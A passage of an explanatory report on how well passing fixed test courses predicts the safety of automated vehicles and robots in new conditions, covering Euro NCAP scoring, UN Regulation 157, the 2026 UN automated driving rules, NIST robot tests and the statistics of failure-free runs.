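# How well passing fixed tests predicts the safety of autonomous systems in new conditions

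## What a fixed test course is and what a pass is taken to mean

Regulators, rating bodies and researchers judge self-driving cars, automatic braking systems and robots largely by tests whose conditions they set in advance. A fixed test course is a set of such conditions, on a track or in simulation, that the developer knows before the system is tested. Officials and buyers tend to treat the result as a measure of safety on real roads, where the light, traffic and people differ from those on the course.

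In one test by Euro NCAP, the organisation that gives new cars in Europe their star ratings, an adult-sized dummy walks at 5 km/h from the kerb side into the path of a car. The car approaches at a set speed between 10 and 60 km/h, and nobody touches the brake. The test shows whether automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when it detects an imminent collision, stops it in time. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) fixes nearly everything else. The track must be dry, paved and close to level, the air between 5 and 40 °C, and the wind below 10 m/s. Daytime runs need more than 2,000 lux of even light, and the car may not drive towards or away from direct sun. The dummy's speed may vary by 0.2 km/h.

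A pass criterion is the rule for scoring a test run. The simplest is that the car must not touch the dummy. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the US legal standard for AEB, includes a requirement of this kind. Euro NCAP instead gives partial credit based on impact speed. In the basic range of a 60 km/h test, a car earns full credit for avoiding contact, three quarters for hitting the dummy at up to 10 km/h, half at up to 20 km/h, a quarter at up to 30 km/h, and nothing above that. A car that slows from 60 to 8 km/h before hitting the dummy would therefore fail a no-contact test but earn three quarters of the credit under Euro NCAP's scoring.

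The result of a single run may be partly luck, so testers repeat runs. If a car falls short of its maker's prediction in a standard Euro NCAP check, the laboratory may run the test twice more, and the car must succeed both times. The pass rate is the share of test runs, or of test scenarios, in which the system meets the criterion. A 90 percent pass rate can therefore mean that the system passed nine of ten runs of one scenario, which describes its reliability in that scenario, or that it passed nine of ten different scenarios, which describes the breadth of conditions it can handle.

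A score combines results using weights. Euro NCAP's daytime version of the dummy test has thirty combinations of six car speeds and five points of impact across the car's front. The manufacturer predicts a result for each, and the laboratory checks five at random. The score is based on the predictions, and failed checks reduce it.

### From a description to a test

A scenario describes a sequence of events on the road or in a workspace, including where the participants are, how they move, and what surrounds them. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed three levels of detail that later work has largely adopted. A functional scenario is written in ordinary language. Their example is a car following a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. A logical scenario expresses this as quantities, each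 with a range, such as the lane width, the radius of the curve, and the positions of the two vehicles along the lane. It can also include conditions, such as the truck being ahead of the car, and the probability of each value occurring in real traffic. A concrete scenario gives every quantity a single value.

Only a concrete scenario can be run on a track or in a simulator. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) follows an international standard in defining a test case as a concrete scenario with pass and fail criteria added. Concrete scenarios can still differ in how much they specify. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that are concrete in their attributes from those that are concrete down to the trajectories.

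Turning a logical scenario into concrete ones leaves out most of the possible conditions, because a continuous range contains infinitely many values and testers pick only a few. Menzel and colleagues deliberately kept their example small, and note that the truck alone could also have dimensions, a weight and an engine power. Ten quantities with ten values each give ten billion concrete scenarios. Neurohr and colleagues observe that gaps remain between whatever values the testers choose, and that an undiscovered safety violation may lie in one of them.

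### Where a system works, and how often

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system's designers intend it to work, such as road types, speeds and weather. It does not specify how often those conditions occur, so a night-time crossing on a wet road may be inside the ODD whether it happens hourly or once a year. The operational profile gives the frequency of each condition in actual use.

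With both in hand, one can write down the quantity that a safety claim is about. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, call it the probability of failure per scenario (pfs): the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile. "Failure" can stand for a crash, a near miss or any other event the assessor cares about. If the logical scenarios 1 to n divide up the ODD, then

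pfs = θ₁·Op₁ + θ₂·Op₂ + … + θₙ·Opₙ

where θ is the chance of failure within a logical scenario and Op is that scenario's share of actual use.

A change in the shares can change the pfs even when the car stays the same. As an invented example, suppose an AEB system fails in 1 of 1,000 daylight crossings and in 1 of 50 crossings in the dark. A course with equal numbers of both would give a pass rate of about 99 percent. If 95 percent of the crossings a driver meets on the road are in daylight, the pfs is about 1 in 500. If the share in the dark rises to 30 percent in winter, the pfs rises to about 1 in 150.

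That change is a distribution shift, which means that the mix of conditions in use differs from the mix in testing or training or, as here, from the mix in an earlier period of use. Zhao and colleagues list it among the unsolved problems of their approach, since new roads and roadworks keep changing the operational profile while vehicles are in service.

### Three kinds of novelty

A distribution shift can consist entirely of conditions the testers had already tried. A novel condition is one the test course did not contain, and novel conditions vary considerably in how much they differ from those on the course.

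The new conditions closest to a fixed test are small variations on a tested scenario. For example, the dummy walks 3 km/h faster, faces 20 degrees off its usual heading, or starts from three quarters of the usual distance. Euro NCAP now tests such variations, which it calls robustness layers. Strictly speaking, that makes them part of the course, and developers can prepare for them too.

An untested scenario inside the ODD is further off, since it involves a different event on a road where the system ought to work. When NHTSA was drafting its braking standard, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States, named several scenarios missing from the planned tests: bicyclists and motorcyclists, traffic safety hardware, and vehicles with untested shapes or at odd angles. Most of these may come up on an ordinary commute.

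A system can also encounter situations outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to work in. For example, a snowplough blade on a pickup truck can block the sensors that automatic emergency braking (AEB) relies on. NHTSA expects the manufacturer to have the system switch itself off and show the driver a warning light in this case, rather than brake for the pedestrian. An automated driving system (ADS), which does the whole driving task within its ODD without a person supervising, has no driver to warn. It has to recognise the limit and bring the car to safety on its own, and a course made up of conditions inside the ODD doesn't test whether it can.

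These categories change over time. Neurohr and colleagues note that a list of scenarios may be complete when experts draw it up but incomplete by the time the vehicle is on sale. New kinds of vehicle appear, traffic rules change, and human drivers start to behave differently around automated cars.

### What people infer from a pass

The most modest inference from a pass is that the system would pass the same test again. Repeating the test provides evidence for this, ideally with the margin recorded, because a car that stops two centimetres short of the dummy gets the same mark as one that stops two metres short. The inference holds only for the software the car was running during the test. Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues note in *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* that a remote update can negate earlier test results.

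People also infer that the system would cope with similar conditions. Repeating the same test does not support this inference, because a thousand runs at 40 km/h include none at 45 km/h. The inference requires tests under several conditions, plus a reason to believe that the system performs similarly under the conditions between them. Neurohr and colleagues call this the assumption of smoothness, meaning that a slight change in the conditions produces a slight change in the outcome. The assumption is reasonable for brakes, since stopping distance grows with speed in a way engineers can calculate. It is much less reasonable for perception, because software that has learned to recognise objects from examples may misclassify one after a minor change in the input. The car may therefore classify objects differently in two scenes that look alike to a person.

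Buyers and officials care most about the inference that the system will be safe in use. This inference includes the other two, but it also requires knowing how the system performs across the whole ODD (including in scenarios unlike any on the course), how often each condition occurs, and how bad the failures are. For a driver-assistance system, it also depends on what the driver does, such as whether they leave it switched on. Testing more scenarios is not enough by itself to support the inference. Zhao and colleagues explain that coverage measures which parts of the scenario space have been tested, and that even full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. How low a failure rate a given number of clean runs can support is a separate statistical question.

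A system may also pass a test in a way the testers did not intend. Suppose a self-driving car detects the dummy over the top of the parked cars that should have hidden it, and slows down early. It avoids a collision without having to brake in an emergency, so the result is little evidence of how well it would do so. Schnelle and colleagues warn that passing unmodified versions of such tests may produce "false confidence" in a driverless car. They work for Waymo, which operates such cars and has an interest in how others test them, though their argument does not depend on that.

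### What the test is for

How much we can infer from a pass depends partly on why the test exists. A test for legal approval sets a minimum that every vehicle on sale must reach. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the US standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB) has been in force since July 2024, but most carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, or longer if the Department of Transportation adopts the two-year delay it was preparing in March 2026. While writing the standard, NHTSA proposed that AEB should also work at speeds above those it would test. The NTSB replied that without a dedicated test or an explicit statement of what the system must do, such abilities "remain only presumed".

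A consumer rating helps buyers tell one car from another, so its tests must be neither so easy that every car passes nor so hard that none does, as Schnelle and colleagues put it. Tests chosen for that purpose are not a representative sample of the crashes that happen. Euro NCAP's rating is voluntary and can go beyond the law. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026), a notice from the European Transport Safety Council, gives the example of speed-limit assistance, which the law has required in new vehicle types since 2022. The rating now also checks on real roads whether the limit the system reports is accurate. However, a rating does not oblige anyone to do well. NHTSA put the share of new vehicles meeting the car-to-car braking tests in its own rating programme at about 65 percent, and used this as an argument for a legal requirement.

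Researchers use benchmarks to compare methods. They run different driving programs or robot controllers on the same set of tasks, often in simulation, and rank them by score. This can work well for finding out which method is better at those tasks, even if the tasks have no known relation to an operational profile, but the score can mislead when someone quotes it as a measure of safety.

### How one would check

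Predictive validity is how closely a test score tracks the outcome it is meant to forecast, which here is safety in use. Measuring it requires scores for many systems and later crash or injury records for the same versions of those systems. It also requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, because a popular car will have more crashes than an equally safe rare one. The analyst must then adjust for differences in who drives each model and where. The size of the remaining difference in crash rate between high-scoring and low-scoring systems shows how well the test predicts safety.

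The scores must also vary. If nearly every car gets full marks, analysts cannot tell from the data whether the marks predict anything, even if the test did much to make all the cars safer. A single self-driving system has no comparison group, so the analyst has to compare its predicted failure rate with the observed one. This can take a very long time because serious crashes are rare, so assessors often count near misses and hope that these correlate with crashes.

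Complete data of this sort are scarce, so the case for or against pass rates has to draw on several kinds of evidence:

- Statistical theory gives the failure rates that a run of passes can rule out, and the assumptions under which results carry over to untested conditions.
- Simulation experiments that alter a known test can locate the changes that make performance drop, over far more variations than any track could hold.
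- Track experiments can do the same with real sensors, tyres and brakes, in far fewer runs.
- Comparisons between types of test can show whether a system that does well on recorded data or in simulation also does well on a track or a road.
- Crash records, set against test ratings, come closest to a direct measurement of predictive validity.
- Case reports of failures after deployment can establish that a particular failure is possible and how it came about, though not how common it is.
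- Documented cases of gaming, where a developer raises the score without a matching gain in the quality the test is meant to measure, can show how a score and safety come apart.

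## How test batteries and approval rules are built

Designers of a test programme must decide who picks the conditions, how often to run each test, what counts as a pass, and how to handle untested conditions. The programmes below are ordered roughly from most to least fixed, starting with bomb-disposal robots that repeat a published task up to thirty times and ending with rules for driverless vehicles that the United Nations adopted in June 2026. Under those rules, the manufacturer writes an argument that its vehicle is safe, and officials run their own tests to check that argument.

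### Response robots: the same task, up to thirty times

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, designs tests for the robots that bomb squads, soldiers and rescue teams send into places too dangerous for people. ASTM International, a standards body, turns these tests into standards through a committee that represents users, developers and test administrators equally. A person steers these robots remotely, sometimes with help from automatic functions, so a score measures the robot and operator together.

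Each test method in NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* has four parts. The apparatus, such as a flight of stairs, is a cheap, reproducible stand-in for a task. The procedure is a script for the operator. The metric is a number, for example how many repetitions the robot completed or how far it drove. The fault condition defines what counts as failure, such as a stuck robot or a software problem at the operator's controls.

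NIST's *Maneuvering and Mobility Tests* (2021) contains a typical score sheet for a test of sustained speed. The operator drives the robot forwards along a 24-metre line, keeping the line underneath it, then goes round an obstacle and comes back. Each lap earns one point unless the line comes into view beside the robot, someone touches the robot or helps the operator, or the robot disturbs the apparatus enough to need a reset. Testers can run the trial in ordinary light (300 lux or more) or in near darkness (below 1 lux). Afterwards they record the points, the average speed and the reliability, which is successful laps divided by attempts.

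NIST's usual target is 80 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence. On the score sheet, this means ten repetitions with no faults, twenty with one fault, or thirty with three. A robot that fails once early can therefore still reach the target by doing more repetitions. Organisations that pay for the tests can set stricter figures if a failure on their missions would have serious consequences.

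The difficulty rises in steps. The apparatus has three settings, with at least 0.6, 1.2 or 2.4 metres of clearance at the sides. According to NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*, testers should choose the width based on where the robot will work, regardless of its size, so a robot meant to board a parked airliner takes the tests at the narrowest setting. The ground ranges from flat board through gravel, sand and ramps to "stepfields" of uneven blocks. NIST deliberately keeps these terrains abstract. Much of the apparatus is made from a common type of plywood board with about the grip of dusty concrete, so a laboratory in Germany or Japan can build the same course and get comparable results.

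Robots first do repeated trials of each test on its own. They then do tests in combination, and NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022) gives the example of reaching for objects while standing on ramps. Next, testers build pieces of the standard apparatus into realistic operations. A full evaluation usually covers 20 to 30 test methods and takes less than a week. If the developer changes the robot's configuration, for instance by adding an arm, NIST wants the whole set repeated, because the change may have made the robot worse at climbing stairs.

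NIST's robot tests have no overall pass mark. NIST publishes the results as bar charts alongside those of similar robots, and buyers decide which tests matter for their missions. Operators, however, are graded against an expert driver supplied by the developer, whose score counts as 100 percent. NIST suggests calling other drivers novices if they score below 40 percent, proficient from 40 to 79 percent, and experts from 80 percent upwards.

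NIST writes that the tests "are not intended to surprise anybody" and encourages developers to practise on them. One purchaser wanted small reconnaissance robots that soldiers could throw, so NIST built a wall 2.4 metres high and asked developers to throw their robots over it ten or more times. After each throw, the robot had to drive to a circle on the ground, read hazard labels and pick up spoken numbers. The developers were reluctant at first, but some then redesigned their wheels or changed materials, and NIST judged the robots they delivered to be clearly more capable and reliable. Preparing for the test improved these robots because the test closely resembled the job they were meant to do.

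The guide also claims that a robot and operator who cannot complete the chosen tests will probably fail at the real task, while those who succeed repeatedly are much more likely to manage it, even in a more complex, unknown environment. Failure is the stronger evidence, since a robot that cannot climb plywood stairs has little chance on real ones covered in rubble. The predictive value of success depends partly on the operator, who can look at an unfamiliar staircase and decide to go round it. A robot that chose its own route would have to make that judgement itself, and thirty faultless laps of a known route do not test that ability.

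### Euro NCAP before 2026: forecasts and spot checks

Euro NCAP repeated its tests of automatic emergency braking (AEB) less so that it could cover a wider range of situations. Its *Test Protocol* (2023), which predates the current 2026 scheme, has seven scenarios in which one car is about to hit another. In the largest group, a car approaches a stationary or slower one from behind. The target is a soft dummy car that looks like a real car to cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

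Test speeds rise in steps of 5 km/h, and at each speed the car meets the target in five positions, either squarely or with part of its front. A car with both automatic braking and a collision warning has 130 test points: 45 for braking against a stationary target, 55 for braking against a moving one, and 30 for the warning.

As in the present scheme, the manufacturer forecasts a result for every point, here a colour, and the laboratory drives only a few. It picks ten braking points and five warning points at random, in proportion to the colours forecast, and leaves out any point that the manufacturer has marked red. Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2023) defines the colours by the speed at which the car hits the target. For a 50 km/h approach to a stationary car, they are:

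| Colour | Impact speed | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Green | below 5 km/h | 100% |
| Yellow | 5 to under 15 km/h | 75% |
| Orange | 15 to under 30 km/h | 50% |
| Brown | 30 to under 40 km/h | 25% |
| Red | 40 km/h or more | 0% |

Because results vary between laboratories, a forecast stands if the measured speed is within 2 km/h of its band. The laboratory then calculates a correction factor:

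correction factor = score measured at the checked points ÷ score forecast for the same points

Suppose a manufacturer forecast green for all ten braking points in the draw, and the laboratory found eight green, one yellow and one brown. If the points count equally, the measured score is 9 against a forecast of 10, so the factor is 0.9. Euro NCAP multiplies the manufacturer's whole forecast for these braking tests by 0.9, including the ninety points that nobody drove. If the measured score is higher than the forecast, the factor raises the manufacturer's score, up to the maximum, as in the protocol's worked example, where the braking factor is 1.02.

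The random draw makes exaggeration risky because the manufacturer cannot know which forecasts the laboratory will check. It also lets the laboratory use ten runs to estimate how accurate the forecasts are across a hundred points. The sample comes only from the grid, so it can show whether the forecasts hold for dry, daylit approaches to the back of one kind of dummy car, but not for a trailer or heavy rain.

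The track is also much emptier than a road. No other vehicle or object may stand within five metres of the car's path. The protocol also rules out overhead signs and bridges, strong shadows, manhole covers near the path, and anything in the background shaped like a vehicle. Drivers encounter all of these every day, but such features can disturb the sensors, so removing them makes results easier to repeat and compare.

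Although Euro NCAP's grid was about as fixed as a road-vehicle test gets, Euro NCAP accepted manufacturers' documents in place of track runs for a few conditions. For the head-on scenarios, where another car comes towards the tested one in its own lane, the manufacturer submitted a dossier describing how the system would respond, the speeds and light it needed, the manufacturer's own test results, and evidence from real roads, including how often the system reacted when nothing was there. Euro NCAP awarded points based on this dossier and reserved the right to test. To earn any points for the moving-target tests, the manufacturer also had to supply evidence that the system did about as well at 130 km/h behind a car travelling at 70 km/h as it did at 80 km/h behind a car travelling at 20 km/h.

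Euro NCAP said it aimed to promote such systems, with good functionality, as standard equipment on cars sold in Europe. A car that earned more than three quarters of the points was rated "Good". This is a sensible way to encourage adoption, but the scoring does not tie that threshold to a number of crashes.

### UN Regulation 157 and approval in stages

Unlike Euro NCAP, approval authorities can keep a car off the market. They judge automated lane keeping under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which came into force in January 2021. The United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to it. The regulation covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake within a lane for long periods while the driver does something else but stays ready to take over when prompted. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier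 between the two directions of traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, but since January 2023 the regulation has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

The assessment consists of an audit of the manufacturer's documents and processes, a set of track tests, and a drive on public roads. The road drive comes last, and only after the car has passed its track tests and the authority has carried out a risk assessment.

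On the track, the car has to show that it can:

- keep to its lane
- stop for a vehicle, a person or another obstacle in the lane
- follow a vehicle that brakes hard
- cope with a vehicle cutting in
- avoid a stationary obstacle that appears when the vehicle in front swerves away
- detect other road users as far away as the manufacturer has declared
- change lanes safely, if the system offers lane changes
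- refrain from emergency braking for something harmless, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

The regulation sets some details of these tests, such as a pedestrian dummy that crosses at 5 km/h and a lead vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² or more. The approval authority chooses most of the rest, including the speeds, the type of target and the bend of the road. The authority has to include some difficult runs and some in which no system could avoid the collision.

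The authority may use a simple model of braking to classify cut-ins as avoidable, difficult or unavoidable. A cut-in is avoidable if braking at less than 5 m/s² would prevent the collision, difficult if it takes more than that, and unavoidable if even 7.6 m/s² would not be enough. Suppose a slower car moves in front of an automated car that is closing on it at 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. If we ignore reaction time, the gap shrinks by v²/2a before the automated car slows to the other car's speed, where v is the closing speed and a is the deceleration. That is 10 metres at 5 m/s² and about 6.6 metres at 7.6 m/s². The cut-in is therefore avoidable if the gap is more than 10 metres and difficult if it is between 6.6 and 10 metres. If the gap is smaller, the examiner can only check that the car does not do something unreasonable.

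Because the authority chooses the exact test values, the developer knows only what kinds of test to expect, which makes it harder to tune a car to the course. It also makes the results less comparable, because two authorities may choose different values for the same car. The track-test annex doesn't set a number of repetitions either. Its drafters describe its list of tests as a minimum that applies until countries agree on specific test provisions.

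The pass criteria also apply to conditions that are not tested. An active system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the drafters worded the technical requirements so that an examiner can derive a criterion for any combination of values within the system's limits. No authority can test every combination. For conditions that may occur in use but were not tested, the manufacturer must convince the authority during the audit that the car remains under safe control.

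In that audit, the manufacturer explains how it identified hazards and argues that in each safety-relevant scenario the system adds no overall risk compared with a human driver. The authority then does its own checks. It simulates a fault in at least one component, but under the regulation it should not simulate several faults at once. It may also check unusual situations, such as a driver going the wrong way, faded lane markings or a police officer directing traffic, and for these it can accept a simulation or documents instead of a physical test. Simulation may support the audit but cannot replace the required track and road tests.

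The authority also picks the route and time of day for the public-road drive. The examiners must confirm, among other things, that the system refuses to switch on in a town and that it obeys speed limits. A tunnel, a work zone and a toll station on the route are recommended but not compulsory. Most people in the surrounding traffic do not know a test is under way, which makes their behaviour realistic but impossible to repeat.

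Some governments also grant permission in stages. A driverless vehicle that passes a first test may run limited trials on public roads, and it must pass harder tests before the authority relaxes the limits. Singapore's milestone tests work this way. The advantage is that each stage produces road experience before the next decision. However, the early experience comes from easier conditions, often with a safety driver on board who steps in before a mistake turns into a crash. An authority using these records has to ask how many of those interventions prevented something serious.

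### The 2026 UN rules for automated driving

Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road. A general automated driving system (ADS) may have to handle whatever mix of junctions, cyclists, buses and roadworks its maker has chosen, and a list of track tests covering all of these would be very long. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body, adopted rules for such systems after about ten years of work.

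The new UN rules for autonomous vehicles come as two texts with largely the same content, because countries approve vehicles in different ways. One is a UN Regulation for countries where, as in the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as No. 185. The other is a global technical regulation under a separate treaty, to which the United States belongs. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the text changes nothing in US law unless the government chooses to adopt some of it.

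Under both texts, the manufacturer has four main duties. The required result, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, is a system that drives at least as well as a competent human.

The manufacturer must first run a safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures it uses to find hazards, decide how to handle them and track changes. The system covers the vehicle's whole life, from development to use on the road. Auditors from inside and outside the company examine it periodically. They judge the company more than the car, on the reasoning that a firm with sound procedures is more likely to notice a problem that no test revealed.

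The main part of the application is the safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. For example, a manufacturer might claim that a driverless shuttle will not hit a person who steps out from behind a parked van. It might argue that the shuttle slows down near parked vehicles until it can stop within the distance visible to its sensors. Its evidence might include measured braking distances, sensor trials with half-hidden dummies, simulated variations and records of road trials. An assessor can then challenge any part of the case, such as by asking whether all the braking tests were on dry asphalt.

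The evidence must come from a mix of simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Simulation can cover far more variations than the other two, but a simulator that models tyres or sensors badly will produce many wrong results. The manufacturer must therefore show that its simulation tools are credible and explain their limits. The authorities can ask for demonstrations or run further tests to check the claims in the safety case.

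Once the vehicle is in use, the manufacturer must monitor it, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and update its list of hazards with what it learns. Each vehicle carries a data recorder for this purpose.

The rules' requirements for driving behaviour are qualitative, such as the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Sidley notes that the rules set no numerical performance thresholds. When the drafts came before WP.29 in March 2026, the representative of Japan, who co-chaired the drafting group, described this lack of thresholds as their distinguishing feature. According to the meeting report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), he said they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

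Much therefore depends on how assessors interpret the rules, and a guidance document is meant to help them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of its drafts, the European Commission proposed wording in April 2026 on how to judge whether a manufacturer's tests provide enough coverage. Assessors could consider the operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules, though a footnote says that none of these can robustly document coverage by itself. Under another proposal, an assessor's confirmatory tests may take place inside the operational design domain (ODD), at its boundary or outside it, so they could show whether a driverless car can detect its own limits.

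The drafts are looser about numbers. The Commission's revision removed a reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size from the explanation of how many tests of a vehicle's fallback response are sufficient. It instead encourages the manufacturer to explain its choice of scenarios and their number. A different passage, about the people who take part in tests, encourages manufacturers to show their calculations. The guidance would not require test laboratories to be accredited under the usual international standard for competence and impartiality. The drafters were still revising the document in September 2026.

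### Safety cases or pass/fail tests

Fixed tests let anyone compare the results of two cars that drive the same course, and a second laboratory can repeat the runs if somebody doubts them. The most important advantage is that the person who chooses the test and reads the instruments does not work for the manufacturer. A manufacturer can hardly deny that its car hit the pedestrian dummy, though it can still argue about whether braking for pedestrians is a good measure of safety.

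Fixed tests can miss conditions that a vehicle will meet in service. If a city has a tram line but the standard course has no trams, a shuttle can pass every test without anyone learning how it behaves when a tram crosses its path. Under the 2026 rules, the manufacturer has to describe the road users and traffic in the shuttle's operational design domain (ODD), so the safety case should include trams and give some reason to think the shuttle can deal with them. The manufacturer can use whatever evidence suits the question and revise the argument when the city changes its roads.

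However, the manufacturer also writes the safety case. It selects the scenarios, runs most of the tests and decides how to present the results, and it wants approval. It may leave out trams because its engineers never thought of them, or play down a weak result without stating anything false. An assessor can spot a poor result more easily than a scenario that was never tested. To address this, Regulation 157 requires auditors with proven knowledge of the relevant safety standards, but a company that has spent years on a system will usually know far more about it than the official who reviews it. Because "unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold, two competent assessors could also disagree about the same safety case.

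Countries also differ in whether a manufacturer must convince an outside body that a vehicle is safe before it goes on the road. An approval authority can refuse a vehicle until the manufacturer has answered its questions. Where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, nobody outside the company might review the safety case beforehand, unless national law provides for it. US federal standards must be specific and objective, as Sidley notes, which favours tests with thresholds and makes the UN approach hard to copy directly.

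The shift to safety cases will also make it harder for researchers to measure how well an assessment predicts safety on the road. They can measure this for Euro NCAP because its points differ from car to car. A safety case ends in an approval or a refusal, and every vehicle on the road will have been approved. In-service monitoring should produce better records of what goes wrong, but researchers will have no common test score to compare them with.

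In practice, assessors can combine the two methods. Euro NCAP accepted dossiers for head-on collisions, Regulation 157 pairs its track tests with an audit, and the 2026 rules let authorities test what the manufacturer claims. The independence and rigor of these confirmatory tests matter most. A safety case can gain much of the credibility of an outside test if assessors choose conditions that the manufacturer did not expect. Assessors who mostly repeat the manufacturer's own scenarios learn little beyond whether it reported its results honestly.

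Monitoring then has to catch what the safety case missed. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), Stefano Ammirati of the international federation of motoring clubs calls the rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology, and says the true test will be operational experience. Vehicles will certainly meet conditions on the road that no engineer or examiner thought of. But other people will be on the road when a vehicle first meets such a condition, and a manufacturer's small fleet may drive for years before it meets a rare one.

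## Statistical theory of what a run of passes shows

A system that fails once in every twenty runs has a 60 percent chance of passing ten runs in a row, so ten passes are weak evidence that failures are rare. Statisticians can calculate exactly how weak this evidence is if the runs meet a few assumptions, but runs on a fixed test course violate most of them.

### Runs without a failure

Let p be the chance that the system fails in a single run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who has seen n passes can then ask which values of p would have made that result very unlikely. By convention, the assessor rejects any value that would produce n straight passes less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

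p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, and the probability of failure is the same on each test, the 95 percent upper bound on that probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is 26 percent after 10 passes and 9.5 percent after 30. Getting it below 1 percent takes 299 passes. For runs of 30 or more, 3/n is a close approximation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

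The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A system that passes all ten runs may never fail, but ten runs cannot show that. "95 percent confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above 26 percent would pass all ten runs at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean the failure rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 26 percent.

NIST's target for response robots, 80 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence, applies the same reasoning with lower thresholds. A robot that succeeds in exactly 80 percent of its attempts has an 11 percent chance of completing ten repetitions without a fault. It can also pass by completing a longer trial with a few faults, which raises its total chance of passing to about 20 percent, consistent with 80 percent confidence. At 95 percent confidence, ten repetitions without a fault would show only that the robot succeeds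 at least 74 percent of the time.

### Runs with some failures

Most test results include both passes and failures. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot through ten household and industrial tasks, with ten scored runs of each. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 runs. If we treat these runs as independent trials with the same chance of success, the 95 percent confidence interval for that chance is about 51 to 70 percent.

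The runs covered ten different tasks, though. The model succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. Like every other model in the test, it never got any laundry into the washing machine. The 61 percent success rate weights the ten tasks equally, and a household that mostly wanted its laundry done would see a much lower rate. The model passed all ten runs of each of the three perfect tasks, but with so few runs, its true failure rate on each could still be as high as 26 percent.

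The interval also doesn't apply to an eleventh task. For estimating how the model would do at household work in general, the runs are a sample of ten tasks chosen by the benchmark's designers, not a sample of a hundred. The runs do vary more than on most fixed courses, since each takes place in a new scene with a different room, lighting and layout.

### What a fixed course does to the assumptions

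The formulas above assume that the runs are independent, that the system stays the same throughout, and that each condition comes up as often in testing as it does in use.

A fixed course violates the last assumption, random sampling, because its designers choose the conditions. Euro NCAP's random spot checks satisfy it only within Euro NCAP's own grid of test points. Even within that grid, if ten out of ten checked forecasts were correct, roughly a quarter of all the forecasts could still be wrong.

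Repeated laboratory runs of the same scenario are not independent. Butler and Finelli explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA. Software doesn't wear out. For each input, starting from a given internal state, it produces either a correct answer or an incorrect one. Its failures look random only because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. A deterministic program given identical inputs from the same starting state does the same thing every time, so the thousandth simulator run with identical settings adds no information to the first.

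Repeated runs on a track differ slightly because the dummy's speed varies within its tolerance, the light changes and the sensors are noisy. The repeats therefore show whether the car passes comfortably or only just, but they cover only small variations on one scenario. Suppose a laboratory runs ten scenarios thirty times each and the car passes all 300 runs. The formula for 300 independent runs puts the failure rate below 1 percent. But if the outcome depends almost entirely on the scenario, the laboratory has effectively made only ten observations, and the upper bound is 26 percent. Even that bound is valid only if the ten scenarios are a random sample of real use.

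Developers also normally fix the software after a car fails a test and then try again, so the earlier passes belong to a different program. Reliability growth models can account for this improvement by extrapolating the trend in the times between successive failures. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted eight such models to 51 months of Waymo's road tests in California, in which the software had handed control to the human driver 528 times. After correcting the models for their past errors, they estimated that the median distance to the next handover was roughly 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

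These forecasts help a company plan its tests, but they are not a basis for approving a car. The latest update could have made the software far worse despite the earlier trend, and the model would not reflect this until the next failure.

### From ordinary failures to deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that the number of clean runs needed becomes enormous. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they kill no more often than human drivers do. They treated each mile as a run. If R is the chance of getting through a mile without a failure, n clean miles give confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ, and solving for n gives

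n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

American roads saw 32,719 deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles, so R is 0.9999999891. With C at 95 percent, n comes to about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would need 12.5 years. The same formula gives far smaller distances for less serious events:

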